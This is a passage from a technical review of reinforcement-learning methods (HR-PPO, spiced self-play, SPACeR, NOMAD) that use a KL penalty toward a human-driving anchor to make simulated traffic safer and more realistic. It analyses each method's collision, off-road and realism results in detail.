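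Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the idea to Hanabi, a game in which the players share a score. They trained an agent to play well with a model of human players, and had it choose the action with the highest $Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)$. The penalty matters mostly when two actions are worth almost the same, and the agent then takes the one a person would more likely choose. Without it, the agent may pick an odd action that works with the model of human players but confuses real ones. The finished agent, which also searches ahead during play, did better with strangers of varied skill than human experts did. Expert players also scored more with it than with an agent that had learned a plain best response to a model cloned from human play.

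### HR-PPO: the penalty in driving

Cornelisse and Vinitsky brought the penalty to self-play driving in 2024 with Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO). They penalised departures from the policy they had cloned from the recording cars of 200 WOMD scenes, 30 minutes of driving in all. Self-play used the same 200 scenes, with the policy in training driving every vehicle, up to 43 at once. They tried nine values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.2, and 0.06 worked best.

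The paper prints the training loss as

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi),$$

and anyone who implements it needs to watch the signs. The appendix defines $\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}}$ as the quantity that PPO maximises. Maximising the printed sum would therefore reward the policy for moving away from the anchor. The version that does what the paper describes minimises

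$$-(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi).$$

The code evidently had the right sign, since the divergence stayed small during HR-PPO training but kept growing under plain PPO, while rewards rose similarly under both. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues write the loss with consistent signs in their larger 2026 experiment.

The value 0.06 does not correspond to a $\lambda$ of 0.06 in the left/right game either, because HR-PPO rescales its advantages before each update. The penalty is therefore weighed against rescaled advantages rather than points of reward.

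The most informative test put one policy-driven car among recorded human drivers in 10,000 scenes that none of the policies had trained on.

| Policy | Goals reached | Off-road | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning (the anchor) | 43.95% | 19.05% | 14.40% |
| Plain self-play | 67.40% | 7.00% | 27.30% |
| HR-PPO, self-play | 76.30% | 9.25% | 14.65% |
| HR-PPO, trained alone among recordings | 72.65% | 11.90% | 11.35% |

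Compared with plain self-play, the penalty roughly halved collisions and raised the share of goals reached by nine points. The car also left the road slightly more often, probably because the anchor often does, and the off-road rate rose further with larger $\lambda$.

Self-play HR-PPO collided about as often as the cloned policy that anchored it but reached far more goals, so the reward had taught it to complete trips that the cloned policy could not. The policy trained alone among recordings collided with recorded people less often than either, though Cornelisse and Vinitsky correctly stress that self-play gave the higher goal rate. When copies of a single policy drove every car, the policy trained alone collided 10.3% of the time, against 6.4% for self-play HR-PPO.

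According to the paper's abstract, HR-PPO reaches 93% of its goals, leaves the road in 3.5% of cases and collides in 3%. Those figures come from the 200 training scenes, with copies of the policy driving every car. In unseen scenes, also with copies in every car, HR-PPO reached 86.7% of its goals, left the road in 6.7% of cases and collided in 6.4%. Plain self-play reached 85.7% of its goals, so the penalty did not reduce the share of goals reached.

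HR-PPO also followed the recorded drivers more closely than plain self-play did. On the training scenes, its average path error was 0.54 metres, against 1.32 metres for plain self-play, and its average speed error was 1.8 m/s, against 5.1 m/s. The cloned policy was even closer on both measures, but it reached only half its goals.

Differences in crash rates were largest where vehicles had to interact. In training scenes where the car's path crossed at least one other, plain self-play collided with recorded traffic 40–65% of the time. HR-PPO's collision rate with recorded traffic stayed within about 5–8 percentage points of its rate among copies of itself, however many paths crossed. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed this to HR-PPO keeping more distance and driving more like the recorded people, which helped it anticipate them. Videos on their project page show one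 plain self-play car zigzagging along a highway and another failing to yield, while HR-PPO stays in line and stops.

The main comparison uses a single random seed, so its results may depend on one lucky training run. Cornelisse and Vinitsky repeated the training with ten seeds, but on only 50 scenes to save computation. HR-PPO averaged 91.1% of goals reached and 5.0% collisions, compared with 93.6% and 3.3% for plain PPO. These rates seem to come from tests in which each policy drives among copies of itself, where the penalty should not help much. They suggest that the penalty slightly reduces competence and makes results vary more between runs. The 13-point gap in collisions among recorded drivers is many times larger than that variation, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed.

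Cornelisse and Vinitsky also examined HR-PPO's failures in 100 training scenes and 100 unseen ones, all in log replay. The car failed in 6% of the training scenes and 21% of the unseen ones. About 25% of the failures came from sharp turns or awkwardly placed goals, about 35% from errors in the data, such as goals that no car could reach, and about 35% from not anticipating a recorded driver. They conclude that most of the failures, about 60%, were not failures of coordination. With only about 27 failures in the sample, these shares could easily be off by ten points or more.

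### Can the penalty stand in for missing rewards?

In Diplomacy and Hanabi, the rules define the score, so the penalty only has to choose among good ways of scoring, but nobody has written down the full reward that people act on when driving. HR-PPO rewards only arrival and relies on the penalty, a KL loss, to supply the rest, such as keeping a distance and obeying the rules of the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky leave open the theoretical question of whether the KL loss can compensate for the missing reward terms.

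The formula for KL(policy‖anchor) suggests that it can do so partially. Suppose people care about the rewarded value $Q(a)$ and also about something the designer left out, $M(a)$, such as not startling other drivers. Suppose too that they choose better actions more often but not always, with probability proportional to $e^{(Q(a)+M(a))/\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more erratic choices. Economists call this quantal response. If the anchor copies these people perfectly, the best policy is

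$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;e^{(Q(a)+M(a))/\beta}\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}\;=\;\exp\!\left[\Big(\frac1\lambda+\frac1\beta\Big)\Big(Q(a)+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}\,M(a)\Big)\right].$$

The policy acts as if its reward included the missing term at only a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ of its proper weight. Suppose cutting in saves time worth 0.03, but people count the annoyance it causes as a loss of 0.05, so they usually wait. With $\lambda=\beta$, the annoyance counts for only 0.025 in the policy's choice, and the policy slightly favours cutting in. It favours waiting only when $\lambda$ is more than 1.5 times $\beta$.

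If people behave very consistently, $\beta$ is small and a light penalty is enough. The HR-PPO anchor indeed had very low entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. Its entropy averaged 0.10 for the recording cars in its training scenes and about 0.26 for other vehicles and unseen scenes, while 651 equally likely actions would give 6.48. The entropy may be low partly because the anchor memorised its 30 minutes of driving data, though, and an anchor that puts high probability on the wrong action pulls the policy just as hard as one that is right. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues still listed the effect of the anchor's entropy as an open question in 2026.

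The calculation also assumes that the anchor is accurate everywhere the policy goes and that the other drivers' behaviour does not change during training. Neither assumption holds in self-play. Cornelisse and Vinitsky separately ask whether any conditions guarantee that training with data from an equilibrium ends near that equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem covers only two-player games with exact best responses, where the data are used to set the starting policies. It does not cover a penalty that remains in force during training.

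## How much human driving data is needed

Cornelisse and Vinitsky built HR-PPO's anchor from 30 minutes of human driving, and their simulator was too slow to try many other amounts. Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used PufferDrive to compare anchors made from 10 minutes to 30 hours of driving. They published the study in June 2026 and revised it in October. They named the method spiced self-play because it adds human data to simulated experience like a spice.

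Work on imitation gave little reason to expect that such amounts would be enough. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that closed-loop results improved as Waymo engineers scaled up training, using about 500,000 hours of driving. According to *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of models that drive from camera images, reducing the error in the predicted end position by 1% would take about 4,000 hours on top of the 8,192 already used, and reducing it by 3% would take about 29,000. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that closed-loop driving does not keep improving with more data alone, and that safety may depend more on which situations the data cover.

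### Four anchors and one reward

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues cloned their anchors from 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 WOMD scenes. They used only the recording car's nine seconds of driving from each scene, for totals of 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours. Each anchor is a network with about 776,000 parameters and no memory of earlier steps.

They then froze each anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play. The reward was the same as in plain self-play, and the KL penalty's weight was $\lambda$ = 0.075 for every anchor. Each run covered 20 billion steps and took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. With the 30-minute anchor, a run included more than a million simulated decisions for each human decision in the data.

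The anchors drove poorly. In unseen scenes, the 10-minute anchor's most likely action matched the recorded one 23% of the time, compared with 36% for the 30-minute anchor and 53% for the 30-hour anchor. The 10-minute anchor's choice was within five steps of the recorded value 72% of the time, and the 30-minute anchor's was 87% of the time. Driving among recorded traffic, the 30-minute anchor reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of cases.

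The table shows how the finished policies performed in log replay on 10,000 scenes that they had not trained on. A clean arrival means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Method | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain self-play | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | Spiced self-play | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
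| 30 minutes | Spiced self-play | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | Spiced self-play | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | Spiced self-play | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days | SMART (imitation) | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions to a third of plain self-play's rate. The paper gives margins of ±0.5 points for the plain policy and ±0.3 for the 30-minute one. If these are standard errors, the difference is about 2.4 times its own standard error, so it is probably real. The 10-minute result is not clearly different from plain self-play's, and the results for the three larger anchors are too close to rank. The table covers the best trained policies, and the published settings list a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

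Using 30 minutes of human driving data as an anchor barely changed the rate of clean arrivals, which was 96.8% with the data and 96.7% without it, because the policy trained with the data left the road more than twice as often. The paper's headline chart doesn't show this because it subtracts at-fault collisions from completed trips but not departures from the road.

The extra off-road events may matter less than they seem to. The recorded drivers' rounded actions took 1.2% of cars off the road, so a policy that copied people perfectly would have about the same off-road rate as the spiced policies. Some of those events are probably map errors, and crossing a mapped kerb line is usually less serious than hitting someone. The 10-minute anchor's results are more serious. Its policy had more collisions overall and fewer clean arrivals than plain self-play, which shows that a bad enough anchor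 can make a policy worse.

### A slower driver who hits less hard

Spiced self-play had its clearest effect on speed. It lengthened the average trip from 38 steps to 64 and cut the mean error along the direction of travel from 13.33 metres to 5.56. The mean sideways error fell from 2.39 metres to 1.27, and the average displacement error fell from 14.07 metres to 5.93.

The spiced policy still reached its goals sooner than human drivers would. Each goal is the recorded driver's final position, so a car that keeps the human pace needs close to 90 steps, unless the driver stopped early. By this rough estimate, the penalty closed about half of the gap to human pace. The earlier calculation for HR-PPO also predicts a partial correction when a penalty has to make up for a missing reward term.

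The collisions that remained were milder. The mean change in velocity at impact fell from 2.09 to 1.71 m/s, and the largest from 13.71 to 8.09 m/s. The two policies' collisions looked almost the same below 5 m/s but differed in the severe range. The paper's discussion reports that 14.3% of the plain policy's collisions exceeded 15 mph, compared with 7.5% of the spiced policy's. A table in the same study gives 23.3% for the plain policy, the figure cited earlier, so the exact share is uncertain.

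Combining the lower pair of shares with the at-fault rates gives about 30 severe at-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes for plain self-play and about five for the spiced policy. This is roughly a sixfold reduction, but five events are too few to estimate it precisely.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues also watched the policies drive and report that the spiced ones kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions. They knew which policy they were watching, so this is weaker evidence than the measurements.

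### Realism rises once and stops

Adding an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving raised the realism score of plain self-play from 0.680 to 0.725, with gains on every feature. Anchors trained on more driving did not raise it further. SMART, which was trained on all of WOMD, scored 0.755, so the anchor closed about 60% of the gap to SMART, regardless of how much driving it was trained on.

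The researchers take the plateau as a sign that the quality of the anchor is the limit. Their own measurements fit poorly with this explanation, because the anchors improved with more data but the realism score did not change. Clean arrivals in log replay rose from 37% for the 30-minute anchor to 67% for the 30-hour one.

A limitation shared by all four anchors seems a more likely cause. They have no memory, so they cannot distinguish a driver who has been slowing for two seconds from one who has just begun. They were also trained only on the recording car's driving, while the realism score covers pedestrians and cyclists as well. The published method describes no exemption from the penalty for pedestrians, so the penalty would pull them towards an anchor trained only on car driving. The reward also still favours haste, whichever anchor is used. The study does not separate these possibilities.

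### Was the comparison with SMART fair?

Spiced self-play had an at-fault collision rate of 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data, while SMART, an imitation policy, had a rate of 1.6% with 52 days. However, the two policies had different information. Each self-play agent observes the coordinates of its goal at every step. SMART receives no destination, either in Wu and colleagues' original design or in the version compared here, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues describe their SMART set-up in some detail and mention no goals.

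This makes the clean-arrival column nearly meaningless for SMART. If the recorded driver turned left and SMART safely drives straight on, the run counts as a failure to arrive.

The missing goal probably raises SMART's collision rate too. The recorded driver's route was clear of traffic in the recording, and an agent that knows the destination is likely to take roughly that route. A model that chooses another turn crosses the paths of replayed cars that cannot respond to it. So SMART's 1.6% probably overstates how often it would hit people, by an unknown amount.

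SMART's off-road rate when it controls every road user is also suspect. It left the road in 53–56% of cases whether it had trained on 10 minutes of data or 52 days, but the 52-day version did so in only 1.1% of cases when it controlled one car among recorded road users. Because the amount of training data hardly changed the higher rate, that rate probably reflects how the test treats pedestrians, or cars parked beyond the road edge, more than SMART's driving.

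The comparison at equal amounts of data is more convincing. SMART models trained on the same small sets of scenes had at-fault collisions in 25.0% of cases with 10 minutes of data, 12.5% with 30 minutes, 6.9% with 3 hours and 3.3% with 30 hours. These models had 3 million parameters, compared with 7 million for the full one, but they learned from every vehicle in each scene, so they had more human driving data than those durations suggest. They improved steadily with more data, and half an hour was clearly not enough for imitation, which answers the researchers' own objection that WOMD might be so uniform that half an hour covers it.

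Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues say that their method uses 2,500 times less human data than comparable imitation. They divide 500,000 scenes by 200, or 75,000 minutes by 30, counting only the recording car in both cases. There are other reasonable ways to count:

| What is counted | Spiced self-play | SMART | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording car only | 30 minutes | 52 days | 2,500 |
| All driving used as training examples | 30 minutes | about 260 days | about 12,500 |
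| Recorded scenes used in any way | up to 50,000 | 500,000 | 10 |

The middle row uses the researchers' estimate that SMART learned from about five road users per scene. The last row is less favorable to self-play, which takes its maps, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours). Each goal is a kind of human data because it is the position a person had reached after nine seconds.

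The researchers consider this information easy to obtain, and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* gives some support for that. It describes NOMAD, in which a simple program generates starting positions and goals from a city's map, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. Self-play on these generated scenes worked well, so the recordings behind the last row may be convenient rather than necessary. None of the three ratios measures how much data each method needs for equal quality, because SMART never matched the spiced policies' collision rate on the 10,000 scenes, and the spiced policies never matched SMART's realism.

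### More scenes do more than more human data

The researchers also varied the number of scenes used for self-play from 10 to 50,000 while keeping the reward and the anchors fixed. As the number of scenes rose, the plain policy's collision rate in log replay on the random test scenes fell from 25.2% to about 2%. The at-fault collision rate of the policy with the 30-minute anchor fell from 14% to 0.7%.

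The researchers also write that at-fault collisions for plain self-play fell from 14% to 0.5–1%, which conflicts with the 2.1% in their main results. The lower figure is probably the rate when the policy drives among copies of itself, because they report a 1.5-point gap between the two kinds of traffic for plain self-play, which would make that rate 0.6%.

The effect is clearest on the 200 most interactive test scenes, where the researchers ran every policy ten times per scene. The table shows at-fault collisions in log replay.

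| Scenes used for self-play | No human data | 30-minute anchor | 3-hour anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |

Increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 10,000 cut the plain policy's rate by a factor of eleven, while adding a human-data anchor cut it by half at best. Human data cannot make up for training on too few roads, so a developer with neither maps nor demonstrations should collect maps first.

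The improvement stops between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues found the same levelling-off in 2025, when policies trained on 10,000 scenes drove about as well in new scenes as in the ones they were trained on. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with cloning in another simulator. The cloned policy improved until about 20,000 scenes, while the self-play policy had nearly converged by 10,000 and had much lower collision rates.

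The 3-hour anchor did worse than the 30-minute one in every row, although the differences were small at 1,000 scenes or more. Chance may explain why more data gave a worse result, since the study trained only one anchor per amount of data. The fixed penalty weight $\lambda$ may also contribute, because the best value for a rough anchor need not be the best for an accurate one.

### Practising against recordings instead of copies

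A policy that will be tested in log replay can also be trained in it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained agents alone among replayed drivers, and these agents had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of log-replay scenes, fewer than any spiced policy. The agents did not need an anchor to learn how the recorded people moved, because those people surrounded them throughout training.

That low rate is weak evidence that the agents are compatible with people. They had learned that other road users won't brake or swerve to avoid them, which is true in the test but not on a real road. Their training also used much more than 30 minutes of human driving, because every other road user in the training scenes was a recording.

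When driving among copies of themselves, the same agents collided in 0.8–1.2% of cases, while spiced policies with anchors of 30 minutes or more collided in 0.2% or fewer. The researchers take this difference as a sign that reactive partners, which improve during training, make a policy more robust.

Plain self-play also trained agents with reactive partners, but they still collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of themselves, about as often as the agents that had never trained with reactive partners. If the figures count the same kind of collision, reactive partners alone did not produce the advantage. Policies did best among copies when they trained with both reactive partners and a human anchor. Log-replay rankings depend heavily on how closely training resembled the test, so a small lead there should not decide which policy is more human-compatible.

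### The hardest scenes and reactive traffic

In the 200 most interactive scenes, the benefit of human data depended on who drove the other cars. These are the at-fault collision rates for policies trained on 50,000 scenes:

| Human driving used | Log replay | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
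| 52 days (SMART) | 2.7% | not tested |

The 2.1–2.8% collision rate for the three larger anchors is three to four times their rate on ordinary scenes. The car could not have avoided some of these collisions, but the researchers still count the result as a weakness and attribute it to the lack of interaction in the training scenes.

They also write that spiced policies keep the same lead over SMART and plain self-play here, but their table supports this only for plain self-play. SMART's 2.7% is about the same as the spiced policies' result, even though SMART had no goal. On the scenes that depend most on dealing with other road users, an imitator trained on all of WOMD was about as safe as a spiced policy.

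The gain was smaller in IDM traffic, where the 3-hour anchor gave 3.6% and no human data gave 3.8%, each with a margin of about 0.4 points. Clean arrivals were 89.3% without human data and between 88.3% and 90.8% with it. The anchor helped most in traffic where rushing does the most harm, and rushing does less harm among IDM cars because they brake for the tested car.

More data from ordinary human driving may not fix failures in hard scenes. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to decode a driving network's internal predictions of where nearby vehicles would go. In near-collisions, the networks registered the dangerous vehicle too late, even when their overall driving scores were good. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the network often made the car's intended path safer. The study tested cloned and plain self-play policies, so its results don't show whether an anchor changes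 the timing.

### Why half an hour can be enough

The best-supported part of the explanation is that the skill comes from simulation. With the same amount of human data, HR-PPO collided in 14.65% of cases in log replay and the spiced policy in 2.0%. The simulators, actions and test scenes differ, but the spiced policy, from 2026, also had about 140 times as much practice, in up to 250 times as many scenes. The anchors also support this explanation, since a network that arrived cleanly 37% of the time helped to train one that did so 97% of the time.

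If self-play teaches simulated road users to drive competently, human data is needed only to select among competent ways of driving, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did with 20 observations in their traffic game. A small sample cannot identify one policy among all possible policies, but it can be enough to select among the few that are equilibria.

Another test of the idea used a simple language. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. If each landmark gets its own symbol, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Three observations, one per landmark, are enough to identify the language in use. Yet a listener cloned from observations alone did very badly even with hundreds of them, because it also had to learn how to move. Self-play with a few observations produced a listener that understood its new partner.

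Driving is harder to fit into this account, because half an hour of recordings contains few negotiations over who goes first. In the 2024 study, more than 70% of trajectories crossed no other vehicle's path. If the 200 recordings used to train the 30-minute anchor are similar, at most about 60 of them show such a negotiation, and those are spread over many kinds of junction. That is probably too few to teach the anchor who has priority at each kind. But the recordings contain 18,000 decisions, and nearly every one shows how fast people drive.

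The anchor may therefore work largely by slowing the policy down. The large change in errors along the path and the small gain in IDM traffic both fit this explanation. A slower car also meets replayed road users closer to when the recorded driver did, so its log-replay collisions should fall even if it has learned nothing about priority.

The study lacks the control that would test this, a plain self-play policy with a speed limit in its reward or a discount factor closer to 1. If that policy also reached 0.7%, half an hour of human driving would mostly be a convenient substitute for a speed term. The videos of cars yielding and keeping their distance suggest that the human data does more than limit speed, although slower cars yield more often anyway.

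NOMAD suggests that the human driving data can come from a different city than the one being simulated. It cloned a policy from driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy reached 42% of its goals. NOMAD then continued training it by self-play on Singapore's map, with a simple reward for arriving safely and a KL penalty towards the Boston policy. Success rose above 90% and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765, without any recorded driving from Singapore. The cars evidently learned which side to use from the map, so the Boston data must have contributed habits that apply in both cities, most likely pace and spacing.

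Training produces a series of saved policies in which higher success comes with lower realism, and the researchers used recordings from Singapore to measure both for each policy. A developer with no recordings from the new city could not choose between the policies in the same way, and so might not achieve the reported realism.

It is not yet clear how small the human sample can be or what it should contain. The spiced self-play results come from one sample of each size, driven by experts in one company's cars, and the experiments used recordings and IDM cars in place of people throughout. A different set of 200 scenes might give a better or worse anchor. Repeating the training with several such sets, some chosen for their merges and unprotected turns, would show whether the results depend on the amount of driving or on its content.

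## Using a large traffic model as the anchor

The anchors in spiced self-play had no memory and learned only from the recording car. Realism stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of data, so a better anchor might do more. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used a version of SMART, the token model described earlier, as the anchor for self-play and trained it on all of WOMD. The policy it guided has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth of the anchor's 3.2 million. The anchor runs only during training, so the simulated traffic afterwards runs at the small network's speed.

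### Scoring every move

A KL penalty compares probabilities over the same set of actions, but SMART predicts short movements, while earlier self-play policies chose accelerations and steering angles. Chang and colleagues therefore had their policy choose short movements too. They clustered recorded driving into a list of 200 movements, each lasting 0.2 seconds, and both networks choose from that list. They also retrained SMART to choose five times a second instead of twice, so that the policy could react sooner.

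Training then repeats four steps:

1. Each vehicle runs a copy of the policy, which observes the road and traffic within 50 metres and picks a movement.
2. After a batch of driving, the program gives the anchor the whole scene, including the map and everyone's moves so far.
3. For each vehicle and each step, the anchor returns the probability of all 200 movements.
4. These probabilities enter both the reward and the loss, and PPO updates the policy.

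Generating traffic with SMART takes one run of the network per step. When SMART is the anchor, it scores moves that the simulated road users have already made, so one run covers the whole batch.

If $\tau$ is the anchor, $s_t$ the whole scene and $o_t$ what one vehicle observes, the reward and the objective to maximise are

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \tau(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad J_{\mathrm{PPO}} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\tau(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

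The divergence is KL(policy‖anchor), the reverse of the direction used in HR-PPO and spiced self-play. Every vehicle gets a score at every step, whereas a crash penalty comes only once and doesn't identify the earlier move that caused the crash.

The two additions overlap. Written out, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\tau(a\mid s)\big],$$

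where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. The KL penalty therefore already contains the likelihood term, plus an incentive to keep choices varied. If people wait at a parked van 60% of the time, the likelihood reward alone is highest for a policy that always waits, while the KL penalty is lowest for one that waits 60% of the time. The likelihood term does have one advantage. As part of the reward, it also affects earlier decisions, so the policy can learn to stay out of situations where it would have to drive oddly.

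In ablations that removed parts of the method one at a time, the KL penalty accounted for nearly all of the method's effect. The figures come from the preprint by Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025). Path error is minADE, the error of the closest simulated future.

| Training signal | Realism score | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.43 m |
| Task reward and likelihood | 0.69 | 21.05 m |
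| Task reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.08 m |
| KL penalty and crash penalties, no goal reward | 0.74 | 4.73 m |
| The same plus likelihood | 0.74 | 4.68 m |

With the likelihood reward alone, the policy's entropy fell steadily in training, as the formula suggests it should.

Removing the goal reward slightly improved realism. Agents rewarded for arriving tend to hurry, and once the anchor keeps cars moving as people do, the goal reward is no longer needed to prevent them from standing still. The path error rose a little, probably because a goal reveals where the recorded driver went. Traffic that needs no destinations is also easier for other people to set up in their own tests.

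### Learning from an anchor that receives more

The anchor's probabilities depend on distant vehicles and past movements, which the policy does not observe. Robotics researchers often train this way, with a teacher that has privileged information and a student that does not. When several scenes look the same to the student, it cannot match the teacher in each one, so it learns a compromise across them.

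The KL direction determines which compromise. Ignoring the reward, the policy that minimises the average KL(policy‖anchor) is

$$\pi^*(a\mid o) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log \tau(a\mid s)\,\big|\,o\big]\Big),$$

a geometric mean of the anchor's probabilities. With KL(anchor‖policy), it is the ordinary average.

Suppose a car waiting to pull out can see 50 metres, and half the time a truck is approaching from just beyond that. The anchor waits 99% of the time if there is a truck and 30% if there is not. Under the ordinary average, the policy waits about 65% of the time, and under the geometric mean, 87%. The geometric mean is more cautious because an action that the anchor nearly rules out in one possible scene becomes unlikely in all of them. This caution suits a driver who cannot see far, but the policy will also wait when the road is clear.

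The anchor can also score situations that no recording contains, which log replay cannot do. Its scores are less reliable in those situations, since vehicles often crash when SMART controls all of them.

### Results against SMART and plain self-play

The main test used 2% of Waymo's validation scenes. The models controlled the vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recordings.

| Method | Realism score | Path error | Collisions | Off-road | Scenes per second |
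|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 3.8% | 5.3% | 212 |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 4.4% | 5.3% | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 3.6% | 5.6% | 212 |
| SMART, cloned | 0.720 | 1.8 m | 17% | 13% | 22.5 |
| SMART after CAT-K fine-tuning | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 6% | 9% | 22.5 |

SPACeR closed about 55% of the realism gap between plain self-play and the fine-tuned SMART. It crashed less than either imitation model and ran more than nine times as fast. But adding the large anchor did not make self-play safer. The difference in collisions was well within the margin of error, and the off-road rate barely changed.

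The HR-PPO baseline was probably too weak to support the table's apparent result that a small anchor is nearly useless. Chang and colleagues were generous in cloning its anchor from all of WOMD, but they set its penalty weight to 0.01 because larger values made training unstable. The SMART anchor worked at weights up to 1.0. In the study by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, an anchor cloned from far less data raised realism by 0.045, compared with 0.006 for this baseline.

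Chang and colleagues also used the policies as test traffic for 42 planners, ranging from cautious rule-based ones to self-play policies rewarded for crashing. They scored every planner in log replay, among fine-tuned SMART agents, and among SPACeR agents. The log-replay scores correlated less with the scores among SPACeR agents than with those among SMART agents. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SPACeR traffic reacts more. That is plausible, but unrealistic traffic would also lower the correlation, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations without a trusted ranking of the planners.

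### Pedestrians, cyclists and a disputed gain

In the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded movements during both training and testing. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from the anchor and how much from the recorded people.

The objection is fair, but it matters more for their own question of how little human data is enough than for SPACeR, whose anchor had already learned from the whole dataset. The training description also implies that the plain self-play baseline trained among the same replayed people. If so, their presence alone cannot explain why SPACeR scored 0.031 higher than the baseline, although the anchor might work differently without them.

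Chang and colleagues do not appear to have replied directly. The closest they come is a separate experiment in their paper, in which the policy controlled every road user in training. Each type of road user had its own list of movements and its own output layer, and the realism score counted only pedestrians and cyclists. They report 0.648 for plain self-play, 0.668 for HR-PPO and 0.729 for SPACeR, so an anchor can improve realism without replayed people in the scene. However, they do not report how realistically the cars drove, which is what the objection concerns.

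In this experiment's ablations, removing the KL penalty lowered the score to 0.607, and giving all types of road user one output layer lowered it to 0.685. Chang and colleagues still consider pedestrians difficult, because the simulator penalises them only for being in the wrong place and has no crossings or traffic lights to guide them.

### Choosing between a small and a large anchor

| | Spiced self-play, 30-minute anchor | SPACeR |
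|---|---|---|
| Human data for the anchor | 200 scenes, recording car only | about 500,000 scenes |
| Anchor parameters | 776,000 | 3.2 million |
| Self-play steps | 20 billion | 1 billion |
| Self-play time | 15 hours, consumer graphics card | 24–48 hours, data-centre processor |
| Realism, plain and anchored | 0.680 and 0.725 | 0.710 and 0.741 |
| Collisions among copies, plain and anchored | 1.0% and 0.2% | 3.8% and 3.6% |

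The scores come from different simulators and test scenes, so only the changes within each column mean much. Spiced self-play closed about 60% of its gap to a fine-tuned SMART model, and SPACeR closed about 55% of its own. On this evidence, the large anchor did not improve realism more than half an hour of driving data did.

Using a large traffic model as the anchor took more computing power. The SMART model had to be trained on 16 data-centre processors before self-play began. During self-play, the anchor used so much memory that the researchers halved the number of parallel scenes and cut the map detail each agent receives. Halving the scenes roughly halved the speed. At SPACeR's pace, 20 billion steps would take 20 to 40 days. Much of that time is due to GPUDrive, the older simulator, so a faster simulator would narrow the gap.

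The large anchor still makes sense for some purposes. Half an hour of the recording car's driving contains no examples of walking or cycling, and spiced self-play still depends on a goal reward that encourages haste. A company that already has a large traffic model and wants varied traffic without assigning destinations could reasonably use it. A developer with few recordings is probably better off with a small anchor and many more self-play steps. Neither team swapped the anchors while keeping everything else the same, which would settle the matter.

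### Moving an anchor to another city

Collecting recordings is slow, and driving differs between places, so it would help if an anchor from one city worked in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests this from Boston to Singapore with its NOMAD method, using nuPlan's recordings.

The researchers first cloned a policy from 3,200 nine-second scenes in Boston. A program then generated eight scenes for each of 3,200 pieces of Singapore's map. It placed cars on the lanes, drew speeds around the local limit and set each goal roughly nine seconds' travel ahead. Self-play started from the cloned policy's weights, whereas spiced self-play starts from scratch. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or leaving the road, and a KL(anchor‖policy) penalty of weight 0.08 kept the policy close to the Boston clone.

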